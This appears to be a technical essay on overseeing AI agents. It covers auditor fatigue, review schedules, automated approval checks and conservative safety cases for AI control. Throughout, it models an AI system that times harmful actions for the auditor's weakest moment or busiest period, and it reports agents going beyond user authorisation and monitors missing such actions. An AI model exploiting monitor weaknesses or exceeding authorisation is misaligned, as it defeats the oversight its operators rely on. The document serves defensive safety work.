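A policy is efficient if no alternative does better on safety or usefulness without doing worse on the other. The efficient policies form a frontier. If accuracy is constant at 0.90, the frontier is a single row of the table, the 100-slot session, because every extra break reduces working time and changes nothing else. When accuracy varies, all four rows are efficient, so operators have to choose among them.

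Each step towards shorter sessions loses more working time than the last. Shortening sessions from 100 slots to 50 loses 0.08 of working time and raises the worst accuracy by 0.09. Shortening them from 25 to 10 loses 0.21 and raises the worst accuracy by slightly less than 0.09.

Operators can choose a point on the frontier by fixing the safety requirement first. *The Oversight Game* (2025) does this in a model where an AI agent can act or ask, and a human can trust it or oversee it. Among the policies with zero probability of an unsafe action, the best one has the lowest total cost of asking and overseeing. In the audit game, an auditor with an accuracy below 1 cannot bring that probability to zero if an attempt is certain, so operators have to choose a less strict limit. If they require a catch probability of at least 0.70 at every moment, the longest acceptable session is 34 slots, and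 the system works 77% of the time. An analyst who applied the same rule but assumed a constant catch probability of 0.90 would choose the 100-slot session and end up with a catch probability of 0.554.

Deterrence changes the shape of the frontier. With the threshold at 0.6, sessions of 50 slots or fewer deter the system completely, so safety is 1 in all three rows and the two shortest sessions reduce working time without improving safety. The most useful policy that still deters is a session of 69 slots, with a working-time share of 0.87. But if the true threshold is 0.65, even the 50-slot session narrowly fails to deter, and a well-timed action gets through 35% of the time. Operators who are unsure of the threshold therefore have a reason to accept sessions that seem shorter than necessary.

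### Policies that look better than they are

Rankings can reverse when operators have more than one way to give up usefulness. Suppose that waiting for review halves the value of a flagged harmless action, and that coverage is f^0.2, as in the 1,000-action example. Two policies then have exactly the same usefulness, 0.75:

- 100-slot sessions with a rule that flags 35% of harmless actions, for a coverage of 0.81
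- 50-slot sessions with a rule that flags 20%, for a coverage of 0.72

At a constant accuracy of 0.90, the catch probability is 0.73 with long sessions and 0.65 with short ones. With the decay curve and a well-timed action, it is 0.45 with long sessions and 0.47 with short ones. Long sessions cover more, but the auditor is too tired to make good use of the extra coverage. If the action comes at a random time instead, both policies give about 0.55. These figures don't include the load from the more sensitive rule, which sends the auditor 75% more items and would probably lower accuracy further.

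An analyst can find such reversals by computing each policy's catch probability twice, once with the constant and once at the worst moment of the decay curve, and each time removing every policy that another one beats on both safety and usefulness. Any policy that survives only with the constant should be re-examined. Most of these will have long sessions, because the constant overstates accuracy most there. Accuracy falls as low as 62% of the assumed 0.90 in a 100-slot session, but only to 92% of it in a ten-slot session.

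### If breaks restore less, or accuracy doesn't fall

The last column of the table assumes that a break restores only half of the lost accuracy, and shows the level at which the troughs settle after many breaks. Shorter sessions still help, but each level of safety requires giving up more working time. At a threshold of 0.6, the 50-slot session no longer deters. The longest session that does is 45 slots instead of 69, which lowers the working-time share from 0.87 to 0.82.

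If accuracy doesn't fall at all, the constant column is correct, and operators who cut sessions from 100 slots to 25 would lose about a fifth of the system's work for no gain in safety. Breaks also don't help if they don't restore accuracy, since it then sinks to its floor under every schedule. So if breaks make no difference in a trial, the auditor may be reliable or rest may be the wrong remedy. Operators can tell which by measuring accuracy late in the shift.

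EU rules limit airport security screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work, after which they take a ten-minute break or change tasks. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) compared this routine with an unbroken hour in a simulated screening task. Performance didn't fall in either group, and the breaks reduced only the screeners' distress.

The four-month airport field study mentioned earlier gave a similar result. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. Sessions averaged 35 minutes in the first group and 21 in the second. Screeners caught 85.5% of projected threats with long sessions and 85.7% with short ones. If screeners only rested during the ten minutes between sessions, lengthening sessions from 20 to 35 minutes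 would raise the share of time spent working from 0.67 to 0.78. The real gain is smaller because screeners often do another job between sessions.

These results don't justify removing limits altogether. With so few screeners, the data are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction. Screeners in the long-session group could also stop whenever they felt tired, and those who answered a survey thought that about half an hour was best. The study therefore supports letting auditors choose when to stop more than it supports hour-long sessions.

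*Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of shift scheduling, describes the research on how long people in other jobs can work without a break as apparently contradictory, possibly because the jobs differ so much. Mammogram readers raised more false alarms after a break without finding more cancers, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the readers choose. In the audit game, breaks with this effect would reduce usefulness through both lost time and extra false alarms. Before scheduling rest, operators should therefore measure how their own auditors' performance declines.

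### Caps on items per reviewer

Capping the number of items each auditor reviews limits fatigue, and the system can keep running if another auditor takes over. If two auditors alternate every 50 slots in the running example, the worst accuracy stays at 0.647. This requires a second salary but avoids the working time lost to pauses.

Without a second auditor, capping the number of items reviewed can lower the catch probability. Suppose one auditor reviews a random half of 100 items, the rest go ahead unreviewed, and accuracy depends on the number of items reviewed. The catch probability at the end is then 0.5 × 0.647 = 0.32, compared with 0.554 if the auditor reviews all 100.

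The airport evidence suggests that operators should cap the pace of work before they cap its duration. In the field study, the hit rate fell over a session only when screeners handled many images per minute. Buser and colleagues describe the same pattern in an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez. At more than 5.4 images per minute, the hit rate there fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it held steady at a slower pace.

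Only 15% of the images in the field study were screened under high load, so Buser and colleagues expect that preventing high load would barely change the airport's overall hit rate. This is reasonable if threats arrive at random. But an AI system that can time its action would choose a period of high load, so a cap on pace would improve oversight when the system is most likely to act.

Differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, load, time of day and date combined. Choosing or training better auditors may therefore improve safety more than any change to their schedules.

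### A stricter flagging rule

If the auditor is overloaded, a stricter flagging rule can improve both safety and usefulness. In the 1,000-action example, lowering the false-positive rate from 0.20 to the best setting, 0.04, raises the catch probability from 0.29 to 0.48. If waiting for review halves an action's value, usefulness also rises, from 0.90 to 0.98. Below 0.04, the usual trade-off returns because making the rule stricter reduces coverage more than it improves the auditor's accuracy.

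### An automated check before the human

An automated check can cut the auditor's load while keeping most of the coverage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check in which a fast filter errs on the side of blocking and a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised ones. With both stages, false positives fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Because there were only 52 unauthorised actions, the two-stage check's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

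Suppose the auditor in the 1,000-action example reviews what this check flags, with the same 300 minutes a day. After the fast filter alone, about 85 items arrive each day, so the auditor has 3.5 minutes for each. This gives an accuracy of 0.69 and a catch probability of 0.65. After both stages, only about four harmless items arrive each day. The auditor then has time to recognise almost every harmful action that arrives, and the catch probability is about 0.83. If accuracy were fixed at 0.95, the catch probability would instead be higher after the fast filter alone (0.89) than after both stages (0.79).

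The more selective check also raises the share of harmful actions in the auditor's queue. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about one in six items flagged after both stages is harmful, compared with one in 90 after the fast filter alone.

The check could also replace the human. An automated auditor with a steady accuracy of 0.83 would match the lowest accuracy in the table's ten-slot sessions, and it would need no breaks. It adds little delay or expense. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an automated approver that reads a short report of each command's effects took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide and cost about two cents per task. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, developers who use its check complete about 25% more code changes, although those who adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

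This comparison depends on the accuracy staying at 0.83. The classifier's 89% block rate was flat within a session, but its accuracy can change when the tasks change. The two-stage check that missed 17% of the real overreaching actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the organisation. *Shall We Approve?* describes two further tasks in which Claude Code's check allowed a command the user had requested, despite its destructive side effect. One command overwrote source code and the other deleted database tables.

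Updating the classifier can also change its accuracy, sometimes for the worse. When Apollo Research retested the strengthened classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. The overall catch rate can therefore improve while the classifier gets worse at catching particular kinds of action. If a new model or task lowered the check's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.60, the check would be less safe than a human with 50-slot sessions, and a test of whether accuracy falls within a session wouldn't detect the drop. Operators need to retest the check after every change of model, classifier or type of work.

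Whether the check is an improvement also depends on how carefully the human it replaces reviewed actions. Anthropic says a 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Allocating cases by workload

Operators can divide the work between the human and the machine. FALCON, the system that Zhang and colleagues designed, assigns each case to one or the other based on the case itself and the number of cases the human has already handled. Since each referral tires the human a little, FALCON learns to save referrals for cases where they will help most, while keeping the human's share of the work within set limits.

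Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that treat human accuracy as fixed. They scored each method by its average accuracy over every possible division of work, from all human to all AI. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best of the other four scored 71.0. On three other image collections, FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested every method on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON's lead over the best fixed method grew with fatigue, from 0.8 points with humans who stayed above 80% accuracy to 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. On patterns that the methods hadn't been trained for, the leads were 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points, respectively.

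Fatigue also determined whether it was worth dividing the cases between the human and the AI. When the human hardly tired, no division did better than giving all the cases to one of them. When the human tired at a normal or rapid rate, dividing the cases did better than using either one alone.

All the human reviewers in these experiments were simulated. Their accuracy followed the same family of curves in training and testing, every case tired them equally, and their mistakes were random rather than concentrated on harder cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried a decline measured in real readers of mammogram films, who at first recalled 78% of the cases they should have, and 66% after 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but this was also a simulation, which applied the readers' curve to images of colon tissue. The simulated reviewers didn't recover within a session, so the experiments don't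 test how allocation compares with giving reviewers breaks.

The scores are averages over all cases, and allocation may help more when accuracy is lowest. In the running example, suppose the auditor takes no breaks and an automated check with a steady accuracy of 0.70 takes over after about 35 slots, when the auditor's accuracy has fallen to that level. Average accuracy over the 100 slots rises from 0.673 to 0.731, while the lowest accuracy rises from 0.554 to 0.70.

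## Choosing parameters for a conservative safety case

Comparisons between review policies depend on numbers that most operators will know only roughly, but operators must still decide whether to deploy. A safety case gives the reasons for that decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a safety case as an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended setting.

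Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and other industries followed after accidents of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and also reports the criticisms that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that they can degenerate into paperwork. A safety case for AI oversight that rests on one unexplained catch probability would deserve the latter criticism.

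### Ten parameters

A conservative case errs towards understating safety. For each parameter, the analyst needs to know whether a higher or lower value is more cautious, where a defensible value could come from, and what to do if there are no data.

| Parameter | Cautious direction | Source for the value | If no data exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | Lower | Lower confidence bound from planted tests on rested auditors | Give the review no credit |
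| Decay rate | Faster | Planted tests spread over the session | Assume the floor from the first slot |
| Floor | Lower | Planted tests at the end of long sessions | Assume zero, or ban sessions longer than those tested |
| Peak load | Higher | Busiest period in the logs | Cap the load at the level tested |
| Longest gap between resets | Longer | Records of breaks taken, not the rota | Log auditors out automatically |
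| Coverage | Lower | Harmless test actions inserted before the filter | Count only actions that cannot run without approval |
| Dependence between reviewers | Higher | Both reviewers' misses on the same planted items | Count one reviewer |
| Timing | Towards the weakest moment | What the system could learn about the auditor | Assume the weakest moment |
| Number of attempts | More, if one success does harm | Opportunities before a catch leads to suspension | Suspend the system at the first catch |
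| Age of evidence | Older | Test dates and the fastest decline on record | Treat the evidence as expired |

When operators lack data on a parameter, they can assume the worst possible value, which often makes the safety case fail, or change the deployment so that the case no longer depends on that parameter. The second option is usually better. For example, if the software ends every session after 50 slots, operators don't have to estimate the longest gap between breaks.

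The table omits the deterrence threshold because the calculation below assumes that the system will attempt something harmful. An analyst who relied on deterrence would need an eleventh row for what the system stands to gain and lose, and that row would be the hardest to fill in.

For the running example, suppose that two reviewers check every action that reaches review, and that either can stop it. They start their sessions together and take a fully restorative break every 50 slots. If s is the time since the break and ℓ is the load relative to normal, each reviewer's accuracy is

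q(s) = q_min + (q₀ − q_min) × exp(−ℓs/τ) − (daily drift × age of evidence in days).

Extra load makes the reviewers tire faster, and the last term allows for decline since the tests, with a drift of 0.002 a day. If each reviewer misses with probability m = 1 − q and their misses have correlation ρ, the catch probability is c × (1 − m² − ρm(1 − m)). The last column gives safety with one parameter at its cautious value and the others at their central values.

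| Parameter | Central | Cautious | Safety if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy (q₀) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Time constant (τ), in slots | 50 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Floor (q_min) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Peak load (ℓ) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Longest gap, in slots | 50 | 60 | 0.68 |
| Coverage (c) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Correlation (ρ) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Timing | Random | Weakest slot | 0.63 |
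| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Age of evidence, in days | 0 | 25 | 0.66 |
| **All ten together** | **0.69** | **0.15** | |

The cautious starting accuracy is the lower bound on the accuracy of an auditor who catches 54 of 60 planted items. The two correlations are close to those Kohli and Hossain's team measured among language models, and the other values are illustrative. A model with a constant accuracy of 0.90 and two independent reviewers would give a safety value of 0.79.

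In the all-cautious case, each reviewer's accuracy has fallen to 0.41 by the end of a 60-slot session. Together they miss 49% of the harmful actions they see, which makes the catch probability 0.38 after allowing for coverage. Safety is the chance of catching both attempts, which is the square of that probability, or about 0.15. If the operators suspend the system at the first catch, a second attempt can follow only a miss, so safety rises to 0.38, a larger gain than better evidence on any single measured parameter would give.

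### The worst belief that the evidence allows

Operators usually know something about an auditor before testing it. Suppose that, after similar deployments, they are 80% confident that its accuracy is at least 0.98, and they want to be 95% confident that it is at least 0.90. Bayesian inference can combine this belief with new test results, but it requires a prior that assigns probability across all possible accuracies. The operators' belief doesn't determine how to spread the remaining 20% over accuracies below 0.98. If they choose a convenient curve, it may affect the conclusion more than the test results do, because good auditors produce few misses to learn from.

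Conservative Bayesian inference avoids inventing the missing detail. The analyst states only the beliefs that can be defended, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors gives. After an unbroken run of catches, the worst prior has just two points. It puts 80% of the probability at an accuracy of exactly 0.98 and 20% just below 0.90. Moving the doubtful 20% any lower would help the auditor's case, because a really poor auditor would be unlikely to catch everything. If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence after n catches is at least

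θ × 0.98ⁿ / (θ × 0.98ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.90ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after 19 catches in a row with θ = 0.8, and after 45 with θ = 0.3. The confidence bound described earlier, which uses no prior belief, takes 29. Caution about the prior therefore doesn't always require more testing, but it does mean that no run of catches can support a claim of accuracy above 0.98, because the operators stated no belief about anything higher.

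*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles and finds the same pattern on a much larger scale. It calculates how far a vehicle must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A classical calculation by the RAND Corporation gives 275 million miles. The requirement falls to 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but rises to 476 million if that initial confidence is only 10%. The assessor would need to justify the 90%, for example with a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means.

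A single miss in testing can greatly increase the number of tests needed. In the auditor example with θ = 0.8, suppose that every auditor misses at least one in 1,000 harmful actions. If the auditor misses one planted item, the operators need 61 tests in total instead of 19. The worst prior now puts the favourable 80% on a nearly perfect auditor, who would almost never miss an item, so the miss is strong evidence against the favourable case. Without the one-in-1,000 limit, no number of further catches would be enough.

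Operators who can justify more detailed prior beliefs get less pessimistic results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the prior becomes fully specified.

### How caution can produce optimism

The most pessimistic prior for one question may be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that analysts who overlook this will overstate safety while believing they have been careful.

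The analyst has to find the worst-case prior afresh for every quantity that the safety case uses. In the auditor example, suppose the auditor has caught 19 items out of 19, and the operators want the highest expected miss rate consistent with their beliefs. The worst prior puts the doubtful 20% at an accuracy of about 0.93, because a much less accurate auditor would probably have missed something by now, and a more accurate one would add little to the expected miss rate. This prior puts no probability below 0.90, so if the operators reused it to ask whether accuracy is at least 0.90, they would report complete certainty, when the defensible figure is 95%.

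Records that leave out detail can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record only that the monitor failed, not how. An assessor can still apply conservative inference to the total number of failures. If there were no failures, the result is the same as with a detailed log.

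After a single failure, the number of further correct classifications needed to regain confidence depends heavily on whether the calculation takes the type of failure into account. In one scenario, a monitor failed after about 900 billion correct classifications. It needed roughly ten trillion more to regain 95% confidence when the calculation included the type of failure, and about a thousandth as many when the calculation ignored it. If the assessor could set a lower limit only on the total failure rate, and not on the rate of each type, no number of further correct classifications was enough. Operators who run planted tests should therefore record misses separately from harmless items wrongly blocked.

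Salako and Muhammad also found that when an assessor doubts that successive results are independent, confidence rises at first as the failure-free run grows, then falls towards zero. This is because a very long run may reflect a lasting spell of easy conditions. The same doubt applies if an auditor's 60 planted tests all fell on a good day.

### Does caution add up to an impossible case?

An operator could object that the all-cautious column describes a situation that almost never happens. If five parameters are independent and each has a 1-in-20 chance of being as bad as its cautious value, the chance that all five are that bad is (1/20)⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Operators might abandon a useful system because of this unlikely combination, and they couldn't say how much confidence the resulting safety figure deserves.

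This criticism of cautious estimates is fair for eight of the ten parameters. The other two, the slot in which the system acts and the number of attempts, depend on the system's choices. A system that can choose when to act will choose a weak slot, so the weakest slot shouldn't be treated as a 1-in-20 chance event. The number of attempts also depends on how the operators respond. It makes sense to keep these two parameters at their cautious values and treat the other eight as uncertain.

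With those eight at their central values, safety is 0.39. If they vary independently, an analyst can apply the 1-in-20 standard once, to the catch probability, instead of eight times. A rough method is to find how much each cautious value lowers the catch probability, square these losses, add them and take the square root. The combined loss is 0.09, which lowers the catch probability from 0.63 to 0.54 and safety to 0.29, nearly twice the 0.15 found when all eight are set to their cautious values.

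But assuming that the parameters vary independently also requires evidence, because a staff shortage can raise the load, lengthen the gaps between breaks, delay planted tests and bring in less experienced auditors, all in the same week. If all eight parameters get worse together, the 1-in-20 case is the one with every parameter at its cautious value, and 0.15 is the right figure. Operators have no good reason to claim 0.29 until they have checked how many parameters got worse at once in their worst recorded weeks.

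### Judging a design and choosing one

Caution can also lead operators to choose a worse design. In the 1,000-action example, the auditor needs an average of τ minutes to find the telltale detail, and the best flagging rule depends on τ. Suppose τ is really 3 minutes, but the operators cautiously assume 6. They then flag about 2% of harmless actions instead of 4%, to give the auditor 16 minutes per item. The auditor doesn't need the extra time, and the catch probability is 0.45 instead of 0.48.

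| Share of harmless actions flagged | Catch probability if τ = 3 | Catch probability if τ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (best for τ = 3) | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 2.6% (a compromise) | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1.9% (best for τ = 6) | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Pessimistic values are appropriate once the design is fixed. If the operators have settled on 3.8% and can't rule out τ = 6, they should claim 0.38 in the safety case. To choose between designs, however, the analyst needs to know how each one performs over the whole plausible range. The compromise comes within about 0.01 of the best rule at both values of τ. Someone who cared only about the worst case would still choose 1.9%, giving up 0.02 at τ = 3 to gain 0.01 at τ = 6.

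The error can be larger when the pessimistic assumption is about a safety measure. Suppose the operators have no data on whether breaks help and cautiously assume that they do not restore the auditor at all. Breaks then seem to waste working time, so the operators schedule none. If breaks would have restored the auditor fully, omitting them lowers the worst accuracy in the original 100-slot example from 0.647 to 0.554. The cautious choice is to schedule the breaks but leave their benefit out of the safety case until tests show that they work.

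### How much confidence the argument deserves

Even well-chosen parameters leave doubts about the argument that connects them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such doubts with Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. They applied it to part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which claimed that the operators could detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components, including evidence and assumptions about how well the evidence applied.

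The method has two ways to combine confidence in the components. One multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts (one minus each probability) and subtracts the total from one, which gives a lower bound even when the components are related. With illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product was 0.17, and the doubts added up to more than one, so the lower bound was zero. With either calculation, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment.

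The chances of error also add up across the parameter table. If the analyst has a separate 95% bound for each of the eight uncertain parameters, the 5% chances of error add up to 40%, so the chance that all eight bounds hold could be as low as 60%. To be 95% confident that all eight hold, the analyst needs 99.4% confidence in each. For an auditor who catches 60 planted items out of 60, this lowers the accuracy bound from 0.951 to 0.919. The safety figure calculated from all eight bounds will often still hold if one bound fails, because other parameters turn out better than assumed, but the analyst can't promise this without knowing how the parameters vary together.

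Bloomfield and Rushby regard such totals as more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute measures of confidence, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and only one had a positive view.

Operators can at least compare the parameters' effects to decide what to test next. In the running example, when the action comes at the weakest moment, moving the floor to its cautious value lowers the catch probability by 0.044, and lengthening the gap between breaks lowers it by 0.018. Planting more tests late in the session would therefore help more than keeping better records of breaks.

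The person who approves the deployment may have no technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend a visual summary that shows the quality of the evidence, the strength of the argument, the extent of expert agreement and any numerical confidence. They also recommend testing the summary on its intended readers and stating risks as the chance of harm. An executive should hear that 46 in 100 well-timed harmful actions could get through, rather than that 54 in 100 would be stopped, because the second wording encourages risk-taking.

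It also helps to state the catch probability in the claim, because a reviewer can't check a claim that says only that the oversight is adequate. A claim that could be checked is that the auditors stop at least 54% of harmful actions at the weakest moment of a session, with 95% confidence and at no more than 1.25 times the normal load. The analyst would also have to state the assumption that the parameters vary independently, since the 54% depends on it.

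### Expiry dates and triggers

A claim about an auditor needs an expiry date because the evidence for it gets older. The earlier auditor caught 54 of 60 planted items. If the auditor's accuracy can fall by 0.002 a day, its lower bound is 0.80 on the last day of testing and reaches the critical accuracy of 0.75 about 25 days later. The safety case should expire then unless new tests support it. If accuracy can fall by 0.01 a day, the bound is barely above 0.75 when testing ends, and the safety case should expire within a day.

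The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains similar requirements in general terms. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin that allows for later changes in a model's capabilities and for safeguards that stop working. Their reports must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for going ahead would no longer hold. The law firm Kennedys notes that signatories must reassess their overall safety framework when they have reason to think it has become inadequate, and at least every 12 months. A year is far too long to rely on evidence about an auditor, because even the slower drift of 0.002 a day could reduce accuracy by 0.73 in that time.

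Some events should end the claim before its expiry date. For the running example, the safety case could include these triggers:

| Event | What it undermines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model or new auditor | Accuracy, decay curve and correlation | Discard old tests and start again |
| Load above 1.25 times normal | Decay curve | Hold the excess actions in a queue |
| Session longer than 60 slots | Accuracy at the weakest moment | Pause until a rested auditor takes over |
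| Measured coverage below 0.75 | Catch probability | Withdraw standing permissions |
| Alarm after a run of missed tests | Earlier accuracy results | Suspend the system and retest |
| Confirmed harmful attempt | Assumed number of attempts | Suspend the system and investigate |

Discarding all the old tests after a change wastes less than it may seem to. Zhao and colleagues considered a vehicle whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for the 95% claim. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch under a stronger prior belief.

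A history of improvement doesn't remove the need for retesting. Zhao and colleagues point out that a product can improve on average while some updates make it worse. Safety depends on the version now in use, and anyone who extends the past trend will miss a bad update until failures start to appear.

The order of the response steps also affects how long the system is exposed. In the fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined, the operators have one day to detect a new kind of attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the system offline. Suspending the system before revising the case would cut the exposure from seven days to two. Barrett and colleagues also warn that managers under pressure to keep the system running might not follow the shutdown procedure, and suggest giving the decision to an independent authority.

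Software can enforce some triggers without waiting for a manager. Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), describes a prototype that stores each piece of safety evidence with its measurement and the conditions under which it applies, then blocks any deployment that fails a preset policy. For an auditor, those conditions would include the test date, the AI model's version and the highest load tested. The software still has to combine the evidence correctly. For two models that vote together, Zhao suggests using the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative value. That rule would overstate the catch probability if it were applied to a coverage of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9, because it would give 0.8 instead of their product, 0.72.
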